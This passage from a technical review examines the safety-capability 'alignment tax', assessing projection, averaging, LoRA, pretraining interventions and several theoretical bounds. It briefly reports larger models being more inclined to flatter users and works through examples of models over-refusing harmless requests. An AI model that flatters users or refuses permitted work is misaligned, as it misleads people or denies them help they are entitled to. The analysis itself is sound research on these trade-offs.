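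$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(\theta + \varepsilon)] \approx L(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The first-order term averages to zero because random noise has no preferred direction. Safety can therefore suffer without any systematic opposition between two training gradients, simply because the safety loss curves more sharply. Small batches and large learning rates add this kind of noise to training, and projecting one average gradient against another does not remove it.

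### Averaging with the original model

The last row of the table comes from a running average of the parameters, which Kim and colleagues write as

$$\bar\theta_t = m\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-m)\,\theta_t.$$

The average is meant to retain the original model's safety. But the best results came with $m = 0.25$, at which the original parameters make up less than a millionth of the average after ten steps. If the program copies the average back into the model after every step, the method amounts to lowering the learning rate by a quarter. Neither reading of the formula explains the measured fall from 16.0 to 2.7 per cent, though the benefit may be real.

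A simpler form of averaging has a clearer basis. After fine-tuning, the developer moves the parameters part of the way back towards the original model:

$$\theta = \theta_{\mathrm{original}} + s\,(\theta_{\mathrm{tuned}} - \theta_{\mathrm{original}}).$$

Suppose a developer interpolates between the original model and the tuned model, moving a fraction $s$ of the way towards the tuned one. If the safety loss is lowest at the original model, the new task's loss is lowest at the tuned model, and both are quadratic along the line between them, then the damage to safety is proportional to $s^2$ and the task improvement still missing is proportional to $(1-s)^2$. Going halfway keeps three quarters of the task improvement and only a quarter of the damage. Kim and colleagues report that an equal mixture of the two models brought the share of harmful requests that succeeded below 3 per cent, while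 general quality stayed fairly steady. Interpolation requires no gradients and no second training run, and a developer can trace the trade-off curve by varying $s$.

### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the directions of an update, whether or not they conflict with another objective. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the original Llama model gave harmful answers 75.4 per cent of the time after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, but only 2.4 per cent after LoRA. MMLU scores fell by 14 points with full fine-tuning and by less than one with LoRA. With 5,000 examples, the harmful share after LoRA rose to 44.8 per cent, so the restriction slowed the damage but did not stop it.

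LoRA has worked better for adding refusal to reasoning models, where it preserves most of their accuracy. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* reports results after every pass through the safety data, for three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. This is stronger evidence than a single score per method because readers can compare reasoning accuracy at the same level of safety.

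The proposed explanation is that full fine-tuning changes the weights in many directions that add little safety and can disturb reasoning. The *stable rank* of a weight change indicates how many directions matter, and is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. Full fine-tuning on refusals produced stable ranks of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, whereas LoRA needed only a single direction. In a simplified linear model, the damage grows with the number of unneeded directions and shrinks as the earlier-learned ability uses more dimensions.

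This theory predicts that LoRA helps less when the ability to be protected is simpler, and the same work found that LoRA was not effective for safety training on an ordinary instruction-following model. Low-rank updates are therefore a strong baseline that a projection method should have to beat on reasoning models, but they do not work for every kind of model.

### Safety signals during pretraining

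All these remedies try to change a finished model without breaking it. Another approach is to supply the safety signal during pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score each sentence of the pretraining text for offensiveness, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They then trained on the ordinary language modelling loss, and started with the "good" marker to generate text. This method, *conditional training*, avoids training the model towards two different continuations of the same text, because the model can learn to predict an insult after one marker and to avoid insults after the other.

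For models with 124 million parameters, conditional training lowered the average offensiveness score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Accuracy on Lambada, a test of next-word prediction, was slightly higher than after ordinary pretraining. But when the goal was tidy Python code, the models solved fewer programming problems than ordinarily trained ones.

Korbak and colleagues also compared early and late training, keeping the total amount of text equal and tuning the learning rate and batch size in each case. Models revealed more personal information the later conditional training began, scoring 0.0013 on a measure of this leakage when it was used throughout, 0.0018 when it was used for only the second half of training, and 0.0023 when it was used for only the last tenth. However, the same automatic scorers supplied the markers and judged the results, and determined attackers could still get bad text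 from every model.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues tested the timing of safety interventions on a larger scale, training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens (*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, 2026). They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the danger, added conversations with refusals, and in some runs marked harmful passages. Before the chosen starting point for these interventions, they trained the models only on safe text.

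| Share of training before the safety material began | Average accuracy on seven ability tests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2 |
| 20% | 36.7 |
| 60% | 35.6 |
| 100% (safe text only) | 36.1 |

Starting early did not reduce ability, and it made the models more willing to answer harmless requests. The models trained only on safe text were the least safe before instruction training. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20 or 60 per cent of training gave the safest models at that stage. After further training on mathematics, models that started at 0 or 20 per cent retained their safety best. The ability tests did not include a comparison model trained on unfiltered text, so the alignment tax relative to ordinary pretraining is unknown.

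Neither pretraining study measured gradient conflict or tried to remove it. Both suggest that, at least in small models, a developer can improve safety with little loss of ability by changing the data and the timing.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of projection would start every method from the same model and give each one the same data, including the general examples that projection methods use but plain safety training does not. If OGPSA uses 400 such examples to calculate its reference gradients, the weighted sum should be able to train on them too. Every method should also have the same compute, including the time spent on extra gradients. A method that needs less compute could use the remainder for more steps or a wider search.

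Each method needs a search over its own settings. The weighted sum has a loss weight and a learning rate. Projection's settings include the learning rate, the number of steps and how often to refresh the reference gradients, plus a weight if the method adds one of the losses back. The comparison should also include LoRA and averaging with the original model, since both take little compute. The learning rates should be closely spaced because Xin and colleagues' results depended heavily on the grid.

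Researchers should compare the methods' full curves of ability against safety, and measure refusal of harmless requests separately. With only one point per method, they can't tell whether one method is better or just makes a different trade-off. They should choose settings on one set of prompts and report results on another, with at least three seeds for each setting near the curve. Six weights or equivalent settings, four learning rates and three seeds make 72 runs per method. At the training times that Sun and colleagues reported for a seven-billion-parameter model, running both OGPSA and training with general data mixed in would take about 500 hours in total on their hardware.

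Another control would test whether projection helps by removing conflict or only by shortening the update. Projection usually shortens the update as well as turning it, and a shorter update does less damage whatever its direction. The control runs would keep each update's direction but shorten it to the length that projection would have given it. The shortening has to come after the optimiser, because Adam largely cancels changes in the gradient's length. If projection beats both this control and the tuned weighted sum at the same level of safety, removing conflict has a benefit of its own. If its results fall on the weighted sum's curve, as they did in translation, projection is another way of choosing a weight.

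## Arguments that part of the cost is intrinsic

Training runs can show that a cost was avoidable but not that it is intrinsic, so the case for an intrinsic cost depends on mathematical arguments. Recent ones start from angles between directions in activation space, overlap between data sets, the Fisher matrix, or the nature of safety rules. Most do not fully support their conclusions.

### Young's geometric theory

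Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, considers the activations of a single layer with $d$ dimensions. A unit vector $v$ represents safety. Another unit vector, $c$, represents a capability, and is the direction in which a small change in the activation raises the capability score fastest. If safety training shifts the activation by $\delta$, the changes in safety and capability are

$$\Delta_S = \langle v, \delta\rangle, \qquad \Delta_C = \langle c, \delta\rangle.$$

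The shift can have length at most $B$. This limit stands in for the KL penalty, which is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$ for a small shift $\delta$. Young's main version treats $F$ as a multiple of the identity, so shifts of equal length have the same penalty in every direction.

Only the part of $\delta$ in the plane of $v$ and $c$ affects the two scores. Let $\alpha$ be the angle between $v$ and $c$. A shift of length $B$ at an angle $\varphi$ from $v$ gives $\Delta_S = B\cos\varphi$ and $\Delta_C = B\cos(\varphi - \alpha)$. Eliminating $\varphi$ gives the largest safety gain for each change in capability:

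$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}.$$

This curve is part of an ellipse. When $v$ and $c$ are perpendicular, the full safety gain $B$ is possible with no change in capability. But the two goals share the budget, so a capability gain of $0.6B$ limits the safety gain to $0.8B$.

For several capabilities, let $P_C$ be the projection onto the subspace that their directions span. Young defines the *tax rate* as

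$$\tau = \|P_C v\|^2,$$

which is $\cos^2\alpha$ for a single capability. If training must leave every capability unchanged, it can use only the part of $v$ outside the subspace, and the largest safety gain is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$. Young interprets $\tau = 0$ as no tax and $\tau = 1$ as meaning that "any safety gain requires capability loss".

### Why the tax rate needs a sign

The second interpretation does not follow from the formula. At $\alpha = 0$, where $\tau = 1$, the frontier becomes $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, so safety and capability rise together. Young calls this an unavoidable trade-off, but the one-for-one trade-off occurs at 180 degrees, where $\Delta_S = -\Delta_C$ and $\tau$ is also 1. The table gives the results for a budget of $B = 1$.

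| Angle between $v$ and $c$ | $\tau$ | Capability change at the full safety gain | Largest safety gain with capability fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 180° | 1 | −1 | 0 |

At 60 degrees, a developer who holds capability fixed gives up 0.13 of safety only to prevent capability from improving. At 120 degrees, the developer can gain 0.87 of safety without losing capability, but gaining the last 0.13 lowers capability by half a unit. The tax rate $\tau$ is the same at both angles, so it measures how strongly safety and capability are coupled, while the sign of $\langle v, c\rangle$ determines whether they conflict. One of Young's corollaries describes a "negative tax", in which a capability gain adds to safety, but the definition of $\tau$ and the scaling law built on it use only squares, which discard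 the sign. Zhu and colleagues measured an average whitened cosine of about −0.13 between reasoning and safety. This would correspond to a $\tau$ of 0.017, as would a cosine of +0.13, although only the negative value suggests a conflict.

With several capabilities, $\tau = 1$ is even less informative. Let the capability directions be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If $v$ points along $(1,1)$, a safety step improves both capabilities. If it points along $(1,-1)$, a shift along the first axis raises safety and leaves the second capability unchanged. But if it points along $(-1,-1)$, every safety gain lowers at least one capability. In general, every shift that raises safety lowers some capability exactly when $-v$ is a combination of the capability directions with non-negative weights, which is a much stricter condition than $\tau = 1$. This follows from a result closely related to Gordan's theorem.

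When the condition does not hold, the cost comes from the limit on movement. If the two gradients are 120 degrees apart, raising that limit from 1 to 1.15 gives a full unit of safety with no loss of capability. The developer sets the limit through the KL penalty, so this cost may be avoidable, but the theory describes only small shifts and the result may not hold for larger ones.

Young applies the same geometry to two safety goals, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, whose directions have cosine $\rho$. If a capability direction has cosines $a$ and $b$ with them, holding that capability fixed changes the cosine between the goals to

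$$\frac{\rho - ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}.$$

For $\rho = -0.2$, $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, the cosine rises to 0.07, so protecting the capability removes the conflict between the goals. Young states as a theorem that protection always helps when $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs, but the proof works only if $\rho - ab$ is not negative. This condition fails for $\rho = -0.5$, $a = 0.6$ and $b = -0.1$, where the cosine falls to −0.55 and the conflict gets worse.

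### The part of the tax that shrinks with width

A network can represent more features than a layer has dimensions, so the directions for unrelated features have to overlap a little. Young accordingly splits the tax rate into two parts:

$$\tau = \tau_0 + R(d), \qquad \tau_0 = \sum_i \gamma_i^2.$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the cosine between safety and capability $i$ that would remain in an infinitely wide layer, because the two are related in the training data. The *packing residual* $R(d)$ comes from the shortage of dimensions. The squared cosine between two random directions averages $1/d$, so $m'$ unrelated capabilities with random directions add about $m'/d$ to the tax rate.

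With 100 unrelated capabilities and 4,096 dimensions, the packing part is about 2.4 per cent. Because $\tau$ is a squared length, holding all 100 capabilities fixed leaves $\sqrt{1 - 0.024}$, or 98.8 per cent, of the full safety gain. Without that constraint, the full safety step would change a typical capability by about $B/64$, and random overlaps would raise capabilities as often as they lowered them.

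Doubling the width halves the packing part if the number of capabilities stays the same. If that number grows in proportion to width, the packing part does not shrink. Young calls $\tau_0$ irreducible because widening the layer does not remove it, although different training data might remove it. For a network of fixed width, the packing part may also contribute to intrinsic cost, so Young's split differs from the split between intrinsic and avoidable cost.

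The theory assumes that concepts correspond to linear directions in activation space, and its main version represents safety with only one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of removing a single refusal direction from a model. Refusal of harmful requests fell nearly to zero on two kinds of safety test, but refusal rates stayed between about 0.3 and 0.5 for requests that a model should decline for reasons other than safety. Young's formulas can handle several safety directions, but the developer must then know which ones matter.

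A more serious restriction is that the theory uses one shift $\delta$ for every prompt. Suppose that half the prompts are harmful, half are ordinary, and $v = -c$. A network could shift its activations by $v$ on the harmful prompts alone and answer the ordinary ones exactly as before. Its average shift would be $v/2$, so the formula would still give a capability loss of 0.5. Young acknowledges that real shifts depend on the input, and justifies using the average shift for scores that are also averaged over all the data. But refusal training aims to make a model behave differently on different prompts. The single-shift calculation better suits a method that adds the same vector to every activation.

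### A test across model sizes

Young shows that several known results fit the geometry, including NSPO's small loss of capability, but accepts that any theory with an adjustable angle would fit them too. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) supports the general approach by relating forgetting to the angles between tasks, but it does not do this for safety training.

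As a sharper test, Young proposes measuring the tax rate $\tau_i = \langle v, c_i\rangle^2$ for each capability in models of increasing width. If the rate falls towards zero, the overlap came from packing, and if it levels off, the overlap is intrinsic. No one appears to have published results from this test. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, also found no direct measurements of how the effort or capability needed to hold a fixed safety target changes with model size.

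The test would be hard to run because estimates of directions are rarely precise enough. For an unrelated capability, the typical cosine is only about 0.03 at a width of 1,024 and 0.01 at 8,192. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compared a direction for politically sensitive topics with a safety direction in Qwen3 8B. When the safety direction came from 8 pairs of prompts, the cosine was between 0.14 and 0.45 in the middle layers. With 120 pairs it never exceeded 0.06, so the apparent overlap had been noise. Squaring the cosine adds to the problem because errors of either sign then raise the average. Researchers would need to average over many capabilities, and should report the signed cosine as well as its square.

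*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) compared the safety-refusal direction with a direction for recognising that a problem has no answer. The mean cosine was 0.087 across tests on 11 models, equivalent to a $\tau$ of about 0.008. The cosine is positive, so in Young's terms this small coupling would help both.

The best-known trend across model sizes comes from ordinary benchmarks. According to Canale's review, reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced capability in models below about 10 billion parameters and improved it in models with 13 and 52 billion. A capability loss from packing that shrinks with width could produce this pattern, but so could larger models being better at learning when to apply their safety training. Canale's own pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters measured the training compute needed to reach a fixed target, rather than any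 loss of capability. The compute needed was almost independent of model size for correcting false answers, and grew roughly as the square root of size for correcting risky stated attitudes.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) reports that the correlation between scores on HellaSwag and on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA changes sign with scale. The correlation was −0.989 across eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but above +0.78 among models above 7 billion parameters in other families. The size at which the sign changed varied from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters, and two families trained on carefully selected data showed no negative phase. Amin concludes that the alignment tax is a matter of design.

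However, these were base models with no safety training, so there was no tax to measure. Two scores will show a strong negative correlation across one family if one rises with model size while the other falls, whatever the reason. Amin also divides both scores by the model's width and finds a positive correlation in every family tested. But if width grows tenfold while neither score triples, both ratios fall regardless of how the two abilities are related. Amin acknowledges that this division can create a false correlation.

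*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) more closely compares base and instruction-trained models in three families. It defines the tax as the extra gap from human writers that appears after instruction training, and finds that this gap shrinks as models grow. But instruction training covers much more than safety, and the comparison does not hold safety constant. Developers may also train models of different sizes differently. *aiXamine* (2026) finds that a model's balance between safety and usefulness depends more on post-training than on size, so a family of released models is a poor substitute for models of different sizes trained with the same recipe.

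### Chen and colleagues on overlapping data

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, study a developer who teaches a safe model a new task. In the first of two settings, the developer minimises the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the loss on a safety data set. Let $G_f$ be the amount by which the final task loss exceeds its lowest possible value. Their bound is

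$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x} \hat D(x)\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\right),$$

where the sum covers only prompts that occur in both data sets. $\hat D(x)$ is the share of safety examples with prompt $x$, and $\hat\mu(x)$ and $\mu_f(x)$ are the distributions of answers to it in the safety and task data.

This upper bound limits how large the loss can be, but does not prove that there must be any loss. If no prompt occurs in both data sets, the bound is zero for every $\lambda$, and a fully trained model gives up nothing on the task. The proof compares the trained model with one that follows the task data on task prompts and the safety data on all others. It therefore assumes that the network has enough capacity to do both, which excludes limited capacity as a possible source of intrinsic cost.

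A small example shows the difference between an upper and a lower bound. Suppose that both data sets consist of the same single prompt, which is answered in 90 per cent of the task data and refused in 90 per cent of the safety data. With $\lambda = 1$, the best model refuses half the time. Its excess task loss is 0.37, below the upper bound of 1.76. The cost is intrinsic because no model of any size can bring the sum of the excess losses on the two data sets below 0.74. Proving an intrinsic cost requires a lower bound of this kind.

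Chen and colleagues also bound the loss of safety. One term in their bound shrinks as $1/\lambda$, but raising $\lambda$ cannot remove the others, which depend on how far the available safety data differs from the data that originally made the model safe. *Selective Generalization* describes a practical case in which a small, imperfect set of safety examples failed to stop bad behaviour from spreading to new situations. Giving those examples enough weight to stop it reduced task performance.

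In the second setting, the parameters must stay within a distance $\epsilon$ of the safe model, so the safety loss can rise by at most $\epsilon$ times its steepest slope in that region. Chen and colleagues also state that the task loss falls by at least $\|g\|^2/(2L')$, where $g$ is the task gradient and $L'$ bounds the curvature. That guarantee needs an extra condition, because the step that achieves it has length $\|g\|/L'$, which may exceed $\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is zero, for example, the task loss cannot fall.

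The experiments testing the theory used Llama 2 7B. Training on code, whose prompts overlapped little with those in the safety data, left the smallest capability gap, which is consistent with the overlap argument. But the "safety" data was Orca, a general instruction set, so the experiment measured competition between two kinds of instruction data. Also, only identical prompts count as overlap in the theorem, while the prompts in these sets were mostly just similar.

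### The Fisher-matrix formula

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues measure the harm that a parameter change $\delta$ does to a safe model. They use the same quadratic formula as Springer and colleagues, $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F_A\,\delta$, with the Fisher matrix $F_A$ computed on the model's safety data. Updates that keep this harm below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid around the original parameters. Batra and colleagues define the alignment tax as the task performance that a developer gives up by staying inside the ellipsoid, and they derive a formula for it.

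A two-parameter case shows how such a tax arises. Let the task loss change by

$$-\delta_1 - \delta_2 + \tfrac12\left(\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2\right),$$

and let the harm to safety be $50\,\delta_1^2$. Without a limit, the best update is $(1,1)$, which lowers the task loss by 1 but does 50 units of harm. If the limit is 0.5, $\delta_1$ can be at most 0.1. The best update is then $(0.1, 1)$, which lowers the task loss by 0.595, so the tax is 0.405. The second parameter does not affect safety, so all its benefit remains available.

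*FGCARL* (2026), a paper on medical image segmentation that uses the same approximation, lists the conditions the formula depends on. The original parameters must be at a local minimum of the old loss, so that the first-order term disappears. The Fisher matrix must be close to the matrix of second derivatives, and the update must be small enough for third-order terms not to matter. A released chat model may not meet the first condition, because developers usually stop training before any one loss reaches its minimum.

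Batra and colleagues report that predicted and actual degradation agreed closely on Llama 3 8B across 30 tasks, with an $R^2$ of 0.991. This supports the formula for the harm done by a known update, whether or not curvature affected the training path that led to it. It does not establish that the tax is "unavoidable", as they call it, because that claim applies only to updates inside the ellipsoid, where the quadratic approximation holds. Parameters further away might combine the same safety with better task performance, and a formula based on curvature at the starting point cannot rule that out.

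### The claim that capability gradients oppose safety

Yao (2025) makes a much broader claim in *The Alignment Trap*, stating as a theorem that the gradients for capability and safety are "generally anti-aligned" in highly capable models. If this were true, each advance in capability would tend to undo safety. Yao supports the theorem with a short proof sketch, arguing that capability comes from learning broad patterns while safety depends on sharp and arbitrary exceptions, so training for capability smooths the exceptions away.

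The sketch does not define the two losses, compute an inner product or quantify "generally". The appendix proves other theorems in the paper but not this one. The premise is also doubtful, because language is full of arbitrary exceptions. A model lowers its language modelling loss by learning that the past tense of "go" is "went", and larger models learn more such facts. Whether training erodes a safety rule depends on what the training text contains as well as on how irregular the rule is.

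Opposed gradients would not make safety unattainable either, since some step still lowers both losses unless the gradients are exactly opposite. Yao's other main results do not supply the missing support. One is that robustly safe models have zero volume in parameter space, but in Yao's simulation of 50,000 random linear policies, 0.372 per cent fell below the chosen hazard threshold. That is a small share, but random sampling would be expected to find no such policies if the set had zero volume.

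Measured gradients show no sign of general opposition either. Bhandari and colleagues found the gradients for harmlessness and helpfulness close to perpendicular, and Bach and colleagues obtained cosines of about 0.006 across all parameters. Neither group studied the most capable models, so this could change at higher capability.

Evidence on whether larger models are safer is mixed. Canale's review lists studies in which larger models were more inclined to flatter users, and others in which they were harder to manipulate into harmful answers. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models on planning tasks for robots. Larger models were safer on average, but their safety rate rose only 45 per cent as fast as their rate of producing workable plans. This gap is a reason for concern, but a general opposition between safety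 and capability would suggest that safety should fall as capability rises. Ulurmak and Kurban reach a similar judgement about the alignment tax, and recommend measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming an unavoidable loss.

### Hard cases

The arguments for an intrinsic cost are most persuasive when safety and capability seem to depend on the same thing. Such a cost can come from shared knowledge, limited model capacity or the definition of the score. Training a larger network on the same data reduces a cost due to capacity, and scoring the same answers by a better rule removes one due to the metric. Neither change helps if safety requires removing knowledge that useful work also needs.

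#### Persuasion and manipulation

Young's main example is that persuasive and manipulative writing use the same skills, such as modelling a reader's beliefs and anticipating objections. If so, no amount of scaling would separate them. But a model with these skills need not use them for both purposes. It can use the same knowledge to help a charity write an appeal and to refuse to help a fraudster deceive a victim. The skills may even improve safety, since a model that understands manipulation can warn a user about it, and the overlap would then have a positive sign in Young's terms.

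A cost arises when the model cannot tell harmful uses of a request from legitimate ones. Suppose that 1,000 people send the same request for a message persuading an elderly relative to move some savings, and that 50 of them intend fraud. If the developer allows at most 10 fraudsters to receive help on average, the model can answer only a fifth of the requests. It must therefore refuse 760 of the 950 honest users. A larger model does no better if the text of the request contains no clue to the user's intent. Checking who the user is or asking about the purpose could reduce the number of honest users refused by helping the model distinguish the requests.

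#### Dual-use chemistry

Young also argues that advanced chemistry and making dangerous compounds draw on the same knowledge. How much capability a model must lose to be safe depends on the safety requirement. If the model only has to refuse requests for dangerous syntheses, it can keep its knowledge of chemistry and use it to recognise them. A stricter requirement, that the knowledge stay out of reach even for someone who can retrain the model, protects more, but the developer may have to remove facts that ordinary chemistry needs.

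Under the weaker requirement, a model's capacity affects how many harmless questions it refuses. If 50 of 1,000 chemistry questions are dangerous, a small model might have to refuse 10 per cent of the harmless ones, or 95 questions, in order to refuse 45 of the dangerous ones. A larger model that draws finer distinctions might refuse only 1 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 10. The roughly 85 extra refusals result from the small model's limited capacity, so they are intrinsic to that model but not to the task.

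A large measured drop in performance need not come from shared knowledge, even when two subjects overlap. When Xiao and colleagues erased hazardous biology, most of the drop in MMLU score under the weighted sum was avoidable. In one of their experiments, even PCGrad kept 94.0 per cent of the original score, nearly as much as SAGO, with a similar amount of forgetting. No one appears to have made a comparable measurement for chemistry.

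#### Scores that reward harmful answers

Some drops in helpfulness scores occur only because of how a test counts success. Suppose a test contains 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful, and awards a point for each request the model fulfils. A model that refuses only the harmful requests scores 95 per cent, while a model that refuses nothing scores 100 per cent. No network or training method can avoid this five-point drop at that level of safety. If the test instead awarded points for refusing the harmful requests, the first model would score 100 per cent without any change to it.

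A safety score can have the opposite fault and rise with capability. In the robot-planning tests, the safety rate was roughly the share of workable plans multiplied by a measure of safety intention, which stayed between 38 and 57 per cent at all model sizes. If the share of workable plans rose from 40 to 80 per cent while safety intention stayed at 50 per cent, the safety rate would rise from 20 to 40 per cent, even though the model had not become more careful.

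The language modelling loss has the same defect as the helpfulness test, because it rewards accurate prediction of whatever the text contains, including insults and dangerous instructions. Suppose one token in a thousand belongs to such passages, and safety training raises the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss then rises by 0.005 even if the model predicts all other text as well as before. Some of this increase is intrinsic if the model must make harmful text improbable in every context. Korbak and colleagues relaxed this requirement by adding markers to their pretraining text, so that it applies only after the "good" marker.
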